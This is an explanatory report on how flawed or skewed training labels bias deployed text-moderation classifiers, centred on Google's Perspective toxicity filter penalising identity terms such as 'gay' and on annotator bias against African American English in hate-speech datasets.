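# Deployed Language and Vision Systems Biased by Flawed Training Labels: The Documented Cases

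## What is a flawed training label, and how does it reach users?

A training label is the answer paired with an example that a machine-learning model learns from, such as "this comment is toxic", "this photograph is indecent" or "this reply is better than that one". Chatbots, filters that remove posts and services that tag photographs all learn part of their behaviour from such labels. When the labels are wrong, or record one group's judgement as if everyone shared it, the system repeats the fault when people use it. There are published cases in text moderation, image recognition and chatbots. Their causes are hard to identify because a bad policy or an unbalanced collection of examples can produce much the same behaviour as bad labels, and several well-known failures combine these causes.

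This way of learning is usually called supervised learning. A developer collects examples, labels each with the output the model should produce, and runs a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The procedure measures only agreement with the labels. The model picks up whatever features of the text help to reproduce them (words, spellings, topics), without anyone writing a rule for what an insult is, and applies the same pattern to new text. A model that sorts inputs into categories, or scores how well they fit one, is a classifier. Researchers often call the labels "ground truth", which *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, defines as the "assumed correct labels" that developers use to train and evaluate models.

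### From the guidelines to the live product

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five stages in collecting human judgements: defining the task, writing guidelines with worked examples, recruiting and training annotators (the people, or now often models, who assign labels), checking their work against examples with known answers, and combining several annotators' answers into one. The list describes data for evaluating models, but training labels are produced in much the same way.

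Flawed labels can start with unclear annotation guidelines. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe how OpenAI built the moderation service it offers to outside developers. They found that imprecise instructions made annotators rely on their own judgement and produced inconsistent labels, so OpenAI held regular sessions on borderline cases and then clarified the instructions. Longer guidelines do not always help. In *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), one practitioner objected to making annotators read 140 pages, and another complained that the guidelines never strictly defined which pedestrians were "relevant".

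The people who apply the guidelines range from crowd workers to trained experts. Perspective was a Google service that scored comments for toxicity, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion. According to Perspective API, about 5,000 crowd workers rated some 160,000 Wikipedia comments for one public dataset from the service's makers. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that for some of Meta's newer classifiers, policy staff label a few hundred representative examples to set the standard, then take a couple of months to train expert reviewers, who add a few hundred labels a week. The paper also found that models trained by reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched models trained with ordinary supervised learning on tens of thousands.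 Using fewer examples saves a lot of labelling but presumably gives each mistaken label more weight.

Meta also gets labels as a by-product of moderation. Its *How technology helps prioritize review*, updated in January 2022, says that reviewers who decide on a piece of content are "simultaneously training and refining our technology". A reviewer's wrong decision can therefore harm the person who posted the content and do further harm through the training data.

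Models increasingly do the annotation. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) studied hate-speech detection on TikTok and found that 25,000 machine-made labels, which cost $29, produced a better classifier than a set of human labels that cost $316 on three of the four base models tested. But the errors of classifiers trained on machine labels tended to be more confident. With human labels, between 2% and 14% of the classifiers' errors came with confidence above 0.90, compared with 11–30% for labels from one language model and 21–39% for labels from another. Platforms that send only low-confidence decisions to a human would therefore catch fewer of the errors. Having people check the machine's labels may not help either, since Munir and colleagues report that workers tend to confirm a plausible suggestion rather than make the effort to disagree.

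Several annotators usually label each item, and the developer combines their answers into one label. The simplest way is to take a majority vote, but the developer can also keep the proportion. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, on data from the Google unit behind Perspective, explains that if seven out of ten raters call a comment toxic, a model might learn to predict a 70% likelihood that a reader will find it toxic. The developer then trains the model on most of the labelled examples and keeps some for testing. A live filter also needs a threshold, the score above which it acts. Liu and colleagues chose theirs using another batch of labelled examples, so the labels determined both what the model learned and how readily the filter acted.

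After launch, Markov and colleagues had the current version of OpenAI's model score a random sample of real traffic. They then sent annotators a mixture of random items, items with high scores and items on which the model was unsure. This is a sensible way to find rare material (only 0.04% of sampled prompts involved self-harm), but it means that the current model helps choose which items are labelled to train the next one.

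### Four ways for a label to be wrong

People use "bad labels" for at least four different faults:

- A plain mistake: an annotator in a hurry marks "good morning, everyone" as hate speech.
- A culturally one-sided judgement: annotators from outside a group read a reclaimed slur, a word once used to insult the group that its members now use among themselves without insult, as abuse.
- A bad set of categories: a form offers only "man" and "woman" for every face, so for some people no available answer is right.
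- A proxy that stands in for what the developer meant: the label records how much a patient's care cost, and the developer treats it as a record of how ill the patient was.

Better supervision of annotators helps mainly with plain mistakes. Someone who misreads a reclaimed slur may be following the guidelines exactly. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), in its questions to researchers who commission labels, similarly distinguishes annotations that break the stated guidelines from cases where the instructions leave room for several defensible answers. When the problem is a bad set of categories or a proxy, the annotator may have done nothing wrong. The proxy in the list comes from a US health-care programme that ended up ranking healthier white patients above sicker Black patients.

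That example comes by way of Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, who also give a formal definition of label bias. Write *Y\** for the label the developer ideally wants, *Ỹ* for the label in the dataset, and *G* for the group a person belongs to. There is label bias against the ideal if, for some group *g*,

P(*Y\** = *Ỹ* | *G* = *g*) ≠ P(*Y\** = *Ỹ* | *G* ≠ *g*).

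Label bias means that labels are right more often for one group than for another. Mistakes that are equally common in every group are label error but not label bias. As Li and colleagues point out, nobody can therefore detect label bias from the dataset alone, because the definition depends on a decision, made outside the dataset, about what the label should record.

The formula measures only how often labels are right, so it would miss a case in which annotators wrongly condemn one group's posts at the same rate as they wrongly excuse another's. Studies of moderation therefore tend to compare groups by false positive rate, which is the share of harmless items that a system wrongly flags.

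### Two causes that are not label faults

A model can treat a group badly even when every label is correct. One cause is a skewed association, a link between a word or feature and a label that arises from which examples the developer collected. If nearly every sentence of the form "X is hateful" in a collection really is hateful, a model may learn to flag the form itself, an error Markov and colleagues warn about. Developers can fix this by adding harmless examples of the same form, but not by relabelling.

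The other way is under-representation, where the data has too few examples of a group for the model to learn much about it. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, distinguish this from flawed labels with a hypothetical example of two engineers. One has a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's. She adds photographs of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that predicts which job candidates are suitable, trained on people's ratings of past candidates, and it rarely picks women. He adds data on many more women, but the model does not improve because the new ratings come from the same source and also disfavour women.

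In practice the causes overlap, as Suresh and Guttag acknowledge. A group with few examples in the data may well also have few members among the annotators.

### A worked example

Suppose groups A and B each write 1,000 harmless posts. Annotators wrongly mark 30% of group A's posts and 5% of group B's as harmful, and a model learns to reproduce their labels perfectly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
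| Harmless posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Posts the model flags | 300 | 50 |
| True false positive rate | 30% | 5% |
| False positive rate measured against the annotators' labels | 0% | 0% |
| Accuracy measured against the annotators' labels | 100% | 100% |

Members of group A lose six times as many harmless posts, yet the model gets a perfect score on the developer's test. The test misses the model's errors because the same annotators supplied its answers, and they made the same mistake on every post that the model wrongly flags.

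The example assumes that the annotators' errors follow something in the model's input, such as a dialect word. If the errors fell at random on 30% of group A's harmless posts, a model that always chose the likelier label would flag none of them. But a model trained to output probabilities would score all of those posts near 0.30 and group B's harmless posts near 0.05, so a platform that removed anything above 0.25 would remove all of group A's and none of group B's. If random errors affected more than half of group A's harmless posts, the model that chose the likelier label would flag them all too. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) analyzes a related case, in which a biased process turns good ratings into bad ones for one group only. When the altered ratings outnumber the rest, the classifier that best fits the data rejects every deserving member of that group.

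Li and colleagues show the testing problem with real posts. They took 1,471 tweets, some of them in African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary that many Black Americans use. About ten crowd workers had labeled each tweet, and the researchers kept only the label from the worker whose accuracy differed most between AAE and other tweets. They then trained an offensive-language classifier on those labels, adding more tweets in steps. When tested against the same biased labels, the classifier seemed to do slightly better on AAE tweets than on others, and the difference shrank towards zero as the data grew. But it did worse on AAE tweets when tested against an older set of labels treated as the truth, and that difference widened as the data grew.

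The set-up was a deliberate worst case, and the "truth" was itself a majority vote of crowd workers, so the size of the effect means little. The reversal of direction is more worrying, because a developer who trusted the first measurement would have tried to help the wrong group. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports a related problem in models that outline objects in pictures. An audit that looked for disagreement between predictions and labels underestimated severe bias, because the models had learned the corrupted labels.

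### Why voting may not help

The standard defence against careless annotators is to ask several and take the majority. Muhammadi, Rabiee and Hosseini (2013), in *Crowd Labeling*, give the arithmetic. If each of three annotators is independently right with probability *α*, the majority is right with probability

*q* = *α*³ + 3*α*²(1 − *α*).

For *α* = 0.7 this is 0.784, so a 30% error rate falls to 21.6%. Adding more annotators lowers it further, as long as each is right more than half the time.

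This improvement depends on the three making their errors independently. If they all misread the same posts, the majority is still wrong 30% of the time. If each is wrong about a kind of post 60% of the time, voting makes the labels worse even when the errors are independent, because the majority is then wrong 64.8% of the time.

Independent voting does not make the groups equal either. With the rates from the worked example, the formula gives a drop in error from 30% to 21.6% for group A and from 5% to about 0.7% for group B, so group A's error rate goes from six times group B's to about thirty times. The gap in percentage points can grow as well. If annotators flag 60% of one group's posts and 40% of another's, the gap is 20 points with one vote, nearly 30 with three independent votes, and over 36 with five. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity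 Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) shows that when annotators are biased in the same direction, the bias in a small crowd's vote can grow roughly in proportion to the square root of the crowd's size. It also proves that a large crowd converges on the true labels if it contains enough competent annotators, but developers who pay for three or ten opinions per item do not have a large crowd.

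Human annotators may share errors, and on hate speech their disagreements at least follow a pattern. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined HateXplain, a dataset whose annotators sorted posts into hateful, offensive and normal. It found that 42.6% of disagreements were between hateful and offensive, compared with the third expected if disagreements were spread evenly across the three pairs of labels. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) adds that people targeted by a statement often judge it differently from most annotators. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) notes that annotators with the relevant experience are scarce on general crowd-work platforms and so are outvoted. The majority label on a disputed post may therefore reflect only who signed up for the work, though these findings don't settle who is right about any given post.

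Panels of models are worse in this respect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and counted as correct the majority answer of 100 people. The measure of independence was

*n*ₑ = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* the average correlation between their errors. With *k* = 9 and *φ* = 0.391, the nine votes carried as much information as 2.18 independent ones. When all nine agreed they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, against about 0.02% for independent judges of the same quality. Human panels came out about twice as independent, though that estimate treats annotators as interchangeable. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may differ, but models from different companies shared errors almost as much as models from the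 same one.

### How strong the evidence is, and what counts as deployed

Outsiders can see that a filter removes the wrong posts, but rarely why. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, write that exact causes are "seldom known by outsiders", and mark each classification of an incident as either "known" or "potential". Slightly more than half of the classifications in their first 41 incidents were only potential. Those include each system's purpose, which is nearly always known, so the uncertain share is probably higher for causes alone.

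A scale with three grades is more useful for explanations that blame labels. The top grade is *tested by experiment*: someone changed the labels, or compared models trained on different labels, and found that the behaviour changed with them. The model in the experiment is often a stand-in for the live product. The middle grade is *stated by someone with inside access*, meaning the developer or an auditor who saw the system's data and records. These people are well placed to know, but a company may prefer one explanation to another, and its statement may be only a sentence long. The lowest grade is *inferred from outside*, from the system's outputs or from a public dataset that resembles its training data. Such an inference can be persuasive and still confuse a label fault with a skewed association, since both can make a filter flag the same harmless words. The grades measure support only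 for the cause, so even an indisputable harm can have an explanation that is a guess.

We also need a rule for what counts as deployed, because research papers describe far more biased models than the public ever encounters. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) explains that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, separates "incidents", alleged harms or near-harms involving an AI system, from "issues", harms that someone merely anticipates. A similar distinction works for labels. A system counts as deployed if it was part of a product (such as a social network's filter), a public service that others could build on (such as OpenAI's moderation service), or a public demonstration that anyone could try. Demonstrations are the weakest cases, because the output may insult people but they seldom lose a post, an account or a job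 over it. A dataset full of offensive labels or a classifier used only in research does not qualify by itself, though either can provide evidence about a deployed system.

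## Why did Google's toxicity filter penalise the word “gay”?

Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, released Perspective in February 2017. Nieman Lab (2017) listed the first testers as The New York Times, The Guardian, The Economist and Wikipedia. A website sent Perspective some text and got back a score between 0 and 1, which estimated how likely a reader was to find the text toxic. The score did not measure severity, so a mild insult that everyone would recognise could score higher than a veiled threat.

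Each website chose what to do with the score. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, describe tools that warned people before they posted, tools that sorted comments for human moderators, and tools that published low-scoring comments without review. Jigsaw advised against fully automated moderation. At The New York Times, editors had been reading every comment and could open only about 10% of stories to comments. Poynter (2017) reported that the newspaper began using Perspective in June 2017 to raise that share to 25%, and hoped eventually to reach 80%.

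The service was free, and other AI developers later used it to filter and grade language models. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, put the service's peak at 500 million requests a day and found 241 research papers that used or studied it.

### What Jigsaw told the raters

Under the public definition, a toxic comment is rude or unreasonable and also likely to make someone leave the discussion. The crowd workers who labelled the training data had different instructions, which Rieder and Skop quote as covering a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". A rater could therefore mark a comment as toxic for either reason alone. The instructions cover a rude joke that drives nobody away and a polite remark that drives people away, but the public definition covers neither.

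At least ten workers rated each comment on a four-point scale, without seeing the conversation around it. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the model learned from labels that did not match the definition its users read. Careful annotators could not have prevented this fault in the labels, because they would have been following the instructions. But nobody has shown that it contributed to the filter's penalty for the word “gay”, which has a better explanation.

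### How outsiders found the problem

Jigsaw put a demo online where anyone could type a sentence and see its toxicity score. In August 2017, *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google*, a post on ConceptNet's blog, listed some results. "Christianity is a major world religion" scored 37%, while the same sentence about Islam scored 66%. "Hello, my name is Emily" scored 4%, but changing the name to "Shaniqua" raised the score to 21%.

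The magazine Wired then published a map of America's most toxic commenters, based on Perspective scores. Jessamyn West, a librarian in Vermont, read it and tested descriptions of people in the Perspective demonstration. Engadget's *Google’s comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017) reported West's tests and added more. "I am a gay black woman" scored 87% for toxicity, while "I am a man" scored among the least toxic phrases. Jigsaw replied that Perspective was still a work in progress and that it expected false positives. Fortune (2017) wrote that a site relying on the tool would probably bury any comment containing "I am a gay black woman".

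People typed in these sentences by hand, one at a time, so the results showed that the fault existed but not how common it was. The errors may not all have had the same cause. The Perspective team later told the ConceptNet blogger that names like "DeShawn" scored higher because they were missing from the model's vocabulary, while typical white American names were in it. If so, the gap between names came from under-representation, not from a learned link between those names and insults. The blogger was unimpressed, and added in April 2018 that Jigsaw had changed the demonstration to display low scores as "not toxic" without fundamentally changing the model.

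### What the training data contained

The best evidence on “gay” comes from *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), by Jigsaw's own researchers Dixon, Li and colleagues. They examined a model trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had labelled each comment as toxic or not. The word “gay” appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

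What matters to the model is the reverse figure, the share of comments containing “gay” that were toxic. Bayes' rule gives it, using the overall share of toxic comments, which was 9.6% in the test set that the researchers drew from the same collection:

P(toxic | “gay”) = P(“gay” | toxic) × P(toxic) / P(“gay”) = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58.

So about 58% of the comments containing the word were toxic, six times the average. (The published percentages are rounded, and the true share could be some ten points higher or lower.) The same calculation for other words gives very different results:

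| Word | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Estimated share of its comments that were toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |

The model also had few counter-examples. Half a per cent of the 127,820 training comments, about 640, contained “gay”, and perhaps 270 of those were harmless. Long comments contain many other words that the model can use to classify them, but “I am a gay man” has almost none, so the model relies on “gay” and labels the sentence toxic. Short comments in the training data were also more often toxic than long ones.

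The live scores could be well above 58%. Vasserman's 2019 Jigsaw slides, *Conversation—AI*, list a score of 0.82 for "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today." Part of the reason may be that Jigsaw, according to Hartmann and colleagues, normalised the scores as though half of all comments were toxic. On that assumption, the share for “gay” in the Wikipedia data rises from 58% to about 93%.

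### Testing the explanation

An ordinary test set contains too few identity words to measure this kind of bias. Dixon and colleagues therefore generated 77,000 sentences by inserting about 50 identity terms into templates. Half were harmless, such as "I am a ⟨term⟩ person, ask me anything", and half were toxic, such as "I hate all ⟨term⟩". When two sentences differ only in the identity term, any difference in their toxicity scores must come from that term.

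Their main measure is the false positive equality difference:

Σ (over all terms *t*) |FPR − FPRₜ|,

where FPR is the false positive rate on all the template sentences and FPRₜ is the rate on those containing the term *t*. A model that treated every term alike would get zero. Suppose there were only three terms, used equally often, and the model wrongly flagged 10%, 10% and 40% of their harmless sentences. The overall rate would be 20%, and the measure would be 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4.

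The researchers then tried to correct the model by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words. For each word, they added enough passages to bring the toxic share of comments containing it down to the average for comments of that length. By the arithmetic above, “gay” alone needed roughly 3,200. They didn't have to label the passages in advance, since encyclopedia articles are rarely abusive. They checked 1,000 and found that 99.5% were harmless.

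Adding any passages might have improved the model, regardless of their content, so the researchers also trained a control model with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles. They trained each version ten times. The results include the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one (1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing).

| | Baseline | Control (random passages) | Corrected |
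|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on the templates | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| False positive equality difference | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |

The correction barely reduced overall quality, and the random passages did not help. The totals in the last row are useful only for comparing the models. Each term can add at most 1, so a single run over 50 terms could not reach 74, and the figures are presumably sums over all ten runs. The corrected model's total is 29% lower than the baseline's, which is a clear improvement, but most of the unevenness remains.

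### A skewed association more than wrong labels

The filter penalised “gay” mainly because the word appeared disproportionately often in toxic training comments. People used it in insults on Wikipedia's talk pages, raters labelled the insults as toxic, and the model learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity. Dixon and colleagues added harmless examples without changing any existing labels, and the bias fell.

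The experiment alone does not prove that the labels were right, because the new passages would also have diluted any mistakes raters had made in marking harmless comments about gay people as toxic. Stronger evidence comes from Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, an undated training page for developers. According to the page, Jigsaw had audited the raters' labels before launch. It also describes a second audit, after users complained, which found that most comments containing identity terms for race, religion and gender were labelled toxic, and it says that these labels "were correct".

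That statement comes from people with inside access and is plausible, but it doesn't explain who checked the labels or how they decided that a label was correct. The word “most” is also hard to reconcile with the figures from Dixon and colleagues, unless the audit covered different data. In those figures, about 58% of comments with “gay” were toxic, but only about 19% of those with “muslim” and 11% of those with “black”. Jigsaw's researchers were less categorical in 2019, when they listed the raters' own biases as one possible source of the problem, along with the mix of people online and the way the developer picks comments for labelling. Some wrong labels may well have contributed, but nobody has published a measurement of how much.

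### What reached the live service

Dixon and colleagues ran their experiment on a research model. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues studied the public service, comparing its first toxicity model with the sixth version, which Jigsaw built using the same correction and launched in August 2018.

They needed a better measure because a plain AUC can hide the fault. If a model adds the same amount to every sentence about gay people, toxic or harmless, it can still rank those sentences correctly among themselves. So Borkan and colleagues compared across groups. One of their measures is the chance that a harmless sentence containing a given term scores below a toxic sentence about someone else. On the templates it changed as follows:

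| Term | First version | Sixth version |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The first version of the filter gave harmless sentences containing “homosexual” higher toxicity scores than toxic sentences about other groups more than half the time. The sixth version was much better, though it still did worse on “gay” than on other terms.

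A second measure, which compares harmless sentences only with other harmless sentences, improved little for “gay”, from 0.48 to 0.47, where 0.5 is the maximum. This means a harmless sentence containing “gay” outscored a harmless sentence about another group about 98% of the time before the correction and 97% afterwards. The correction probably saved a lot of harmless comments on websites that remove only comments scoring above a high threshold. But on websites that hold the highest-scoring comments for review, harmless comments about gay people would still tend to wait longer than other harmless comments.

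Template sentences are also easier to classify than real comments. Borkan and colleagues had crowd workers label 1.8 million comments from online forums for toxicity, and 450,000 of those for the identities they mentioned. The sixth version did better for most groups on comments under 100 characters. Results changed much less on comments of all lengths, perhaps because the correction had concentrated on short ones, where the bias was worst. Vasserman summarised the outcome in slides as "mixed results".

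Scores for short comments mentioning Black or Asian people did not improve, and Jigsaw had added no harmless passages for those groups. This fits the explanation, since the bias fell where the team had changed the data and stayed where it had not. It is weaker evidence than the experiment, because Jigsaw published little about what else had changed between the two versions. But word counts do not explain why the live model rated harmless comments about Black people too high, since comments containing “black” in the Wikipedia data were toxic only slightly more often than average. The cause could lie in the labels, in other data that Jigsaw used, or in words that tend to appear alongside “black”. However, according to Fortune (2019), Jigsaw had said that it had helped reduce bias affecting people who identify as gay, homosexual or black.

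### Later audits

Outsiders kept finding the same pattern. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as “toxic”* later reported that "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 32% for toxicity, compared with 3% for the same sentence beginning "As a French man".

By 2024 Perspective had competitors with similar faults. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial services: Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service, and products from Amazon, Microsoft and Google's cloud business. In one experiment they used sentences from the old Jigsaw templates and from HateXplain to make pairs that differed only in whether they named a minority or a majority group. The services gave most minorities higher hate scores on average. Bias against LGBTQ people appeared in all five services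 and was the strongest overall, though Amazon's service was most biased against Muslims and Jews. Sentences with “gay” scored 0.24 higher on average than their majority-group counterparts, but those with “LGBTQ+” scored only 0.05 higher. This suggests that the services were reacting much more to the word “gay” than to the subject of homosexuality.

Perspective did comparatively well. The researchers read a sample of harmless sentences that the services had wrongly flagged and sorted them by apparent reason. Neutral statements that merely named a group made up 6% of Perspective's errors and between 15% and 27% of the others'. Years of work on identity terms may have helped. But Perspective also tended not to flag text without an obvious trigger. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of veiled hate speech, it wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless statements and missed 75.4% of hateful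 ones.

The audit's researchers could not see any service's training data, so their explanation is an inference. They suspect that the developers' datasets label nearly every sentence containing “gay” as hateful. They point to HateXplain, a dataset in which 85% of the sentences they found containing neutral words for minorities carried a hate-speech label. A developer who trained on such a dataset would run into the 2017 problem again, even if every label were correct.

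Perspective's scores also differed between languages. Hartmann and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 study by Nogara and colleagues, which found that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. They also cite a 2021 test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. The low Hindi score seems to come from a lack of training examples. The German result is harder to interpret, because German raters may have been stricter, the German comments may have come from angrier forums, or Jigsaw may have set the scale differently. Rieder and Skop searched for the sources of the training data and found information only about English, French and Spanish.

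### The closure

Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. Jigsaw is not offering customers help moving to another service.

The closure will make open questions about the service even harder to settle. Jigsaw was unusually frank by industry standards. It published its own bias tests, released data and ran a public competition to reduce the bias. Hartmann and colleagues concede that this is partly why Perspective's faults are well documented. But Jigsaw never documented who the annotators were, and it did not fully disclose where the comments came from or how they were labelled. It also retrained the model without publishing a record of the changes.

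Without that information, an outsider can measure a disparity but can't find its cause. A group's harmless comments might score too high because of who rated the training examples, what instructions the raters received, or which comments Jigsaw collected. All three produce the same scores, so someone would have to give the same comments to different raters, or change the mix of comments, and then retrain the model to tell them apart. Jigsaw's researchers could do this for “gay” because they had the data, but nobody outside the company can do it for German or for the complaints about dialect and reclaimed slurs.

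Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets so that researchers can keep studying its behaviour. The archive cannot score new sentences, so researchers cannot use it to run the kind of test that exposed the problem in 2017, when people changed one word in a sentence and compared the scores. Hartmann and colleagues have also asked Jigsaw to release the models for each language and the annotation guidelines.

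## Did annotators cause toxicity filters to flag Black and LGBTQ speech?

Annotators are probably part of the cause, but researchers have directly tested only how annotators affect the labels. People rate tweets in African American English (AAE) as less offensive when someone explains the dialect to them. Classifiers trained on ordinary labels wrongly flag AAE tweets several times as often as other tweets. However, the people who built those training sets found many of the tweets by searching for slurs, which could have skewed the classifiers even if every label had been right. Outsiders have measured similar disparities in Perspective, but can only infer the cause.

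### From labels to classifiers

In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" can mean "I saw him yesterday". Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second less than 10%. They suspected that annotators insensitive to the dialect had labelled its ordinary vocabulary as abuse, and looked for this pattern in two public datasets of labelled tweets.

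Thomas Davidson and others had published one of the datasets in 2017. At least three crowd workers labeled each of its 24,783 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. In the other dataset, by Antigoni Founta and others, five workers labeled each of the 99,996 tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

Tweets aren't labeled by dialect, so Sap and colleagues estimated it using a model built by Su Lin Blodgett and others. That model was built from about 60 million tweets with known locations and US census data on the people who lived there. It uses the words in a tweet to estimate the probability that the tweet is in AAE or in "white-aligned" English, the kind associated with white residents.

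The probability that a tweet was in African American English (AAE) correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the Davidson dataset and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the Founta dataset. Squaring these correlations shows that dialect accounts for about 18% and 12% of the variation in those labels, which is a lot for something that should be irrelevant.

To check whether one very common word had produced the whole pattern, the researchers removed the tweets containing each word in turn and recalculated the correlations. Nearly all of them held. The exception was the label "hateful" in the Founta dataset, where the correlation fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when they removed tweets containing the n-word in its "-a" spelling, which many Black Americans use among themselves.

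Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on tweets they had kept back:

| | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson dataset: wrongly flagged as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Founta dataset: wrongly flagged as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Davidson dataset: wrongly passed as "none" | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta dataset: wrongly passed as "none" | 4.2% | 30.5% |
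| Davidson dataset: overall accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Founta dataset: overall accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |

The classifiers too often flagged harmless AAE as toxic and too often missed toxic posts in white-aligned English. Overall accuracy did not reveal these errors, and on the Davidson dataset it was higher for AAE than for white-aligned English.

The researchers also ran the classifiers on unlabelled tweets. The classifier trained on the Davidson dataset gave AAE tweets an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. On tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey, the averages were 20.0% for Black authors and 13.5% for white authors. This gap is smaller, but measuring it didn't require guessing anyone's dialect.

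### The same pattern in five datasets

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) audited Davidson's earlier dataset and four others by training a simple word-based classifier on each. They ran the classifiers on tweets by users whose language the Blodgett model rated, on average, as at least 80% Black-aligned or at least 80% white-aligned. The figures below are averages over 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each group.

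| Dataset and label | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy: sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem: sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson: offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Davidson: hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Golbeck: harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta: abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Founta: hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |

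The label "racism" was the only exception. The classifiers rarely used it, and one applied it slightly more often to white-aligned tweets.

The two groups also use different words. Black-aligned users wrote the n-word with the "-a" ending in about 2.25% of their tweets, fifteen times the white-aligned rate. Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained that word, and again using only tweets that contained "bitch". Most of the gaps shrank and a few reversed. For example, the classifier trained on the Davidson dataset labeled 57.8% of the Black-aligned tweets with the n-word "hate speech", compared with 64.5% of the white-aligned ones. It labeled over 99% of each group's tweets with that word either "hate speech" or "offensive".

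Those two words are too rare to explain most of the disparity. Together they appear in at most 4% of Black-aligned tweets. The same classifier flagged 22% of all Black-aligned tweets and 8% of white-aligned ones. Even if it flagged every tweet with either word, about three-quarters of that gap would have to come from other tweets.

### Telling annotators about the dialect

Sap and colleagues also tested whether annotators contributed to the bias. They took 1,351 tweets from the Davidson and Founta datasets, spread across dialects and labels, and collected five ratings of each tweet from each of three separate groups of crowd workers. The control group of 110 workers saw only the tweet. The dialect group of 143 workers also saw a computer model's estimate of the tweet's dialect. The race group of 81 workers also saw the author's likely race. Giving annotators this information is called priming.

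Workers said whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The researchers counted "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. The results for AAE tweets were:

| | Control | Told the dialect | Told the likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to anyone: answered "yes" | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to anyone: mean score | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Offensive to you: answered "yes" | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |
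| Offensive to you: mean score | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

All the differences from the control group were statistically significant except the effect of dialect on "offensive to you". These results are the best evidence that annotators contributed to the problem. Every group rated the same tweets, so the way researchers had collected them cannot explain why the ratings fell.

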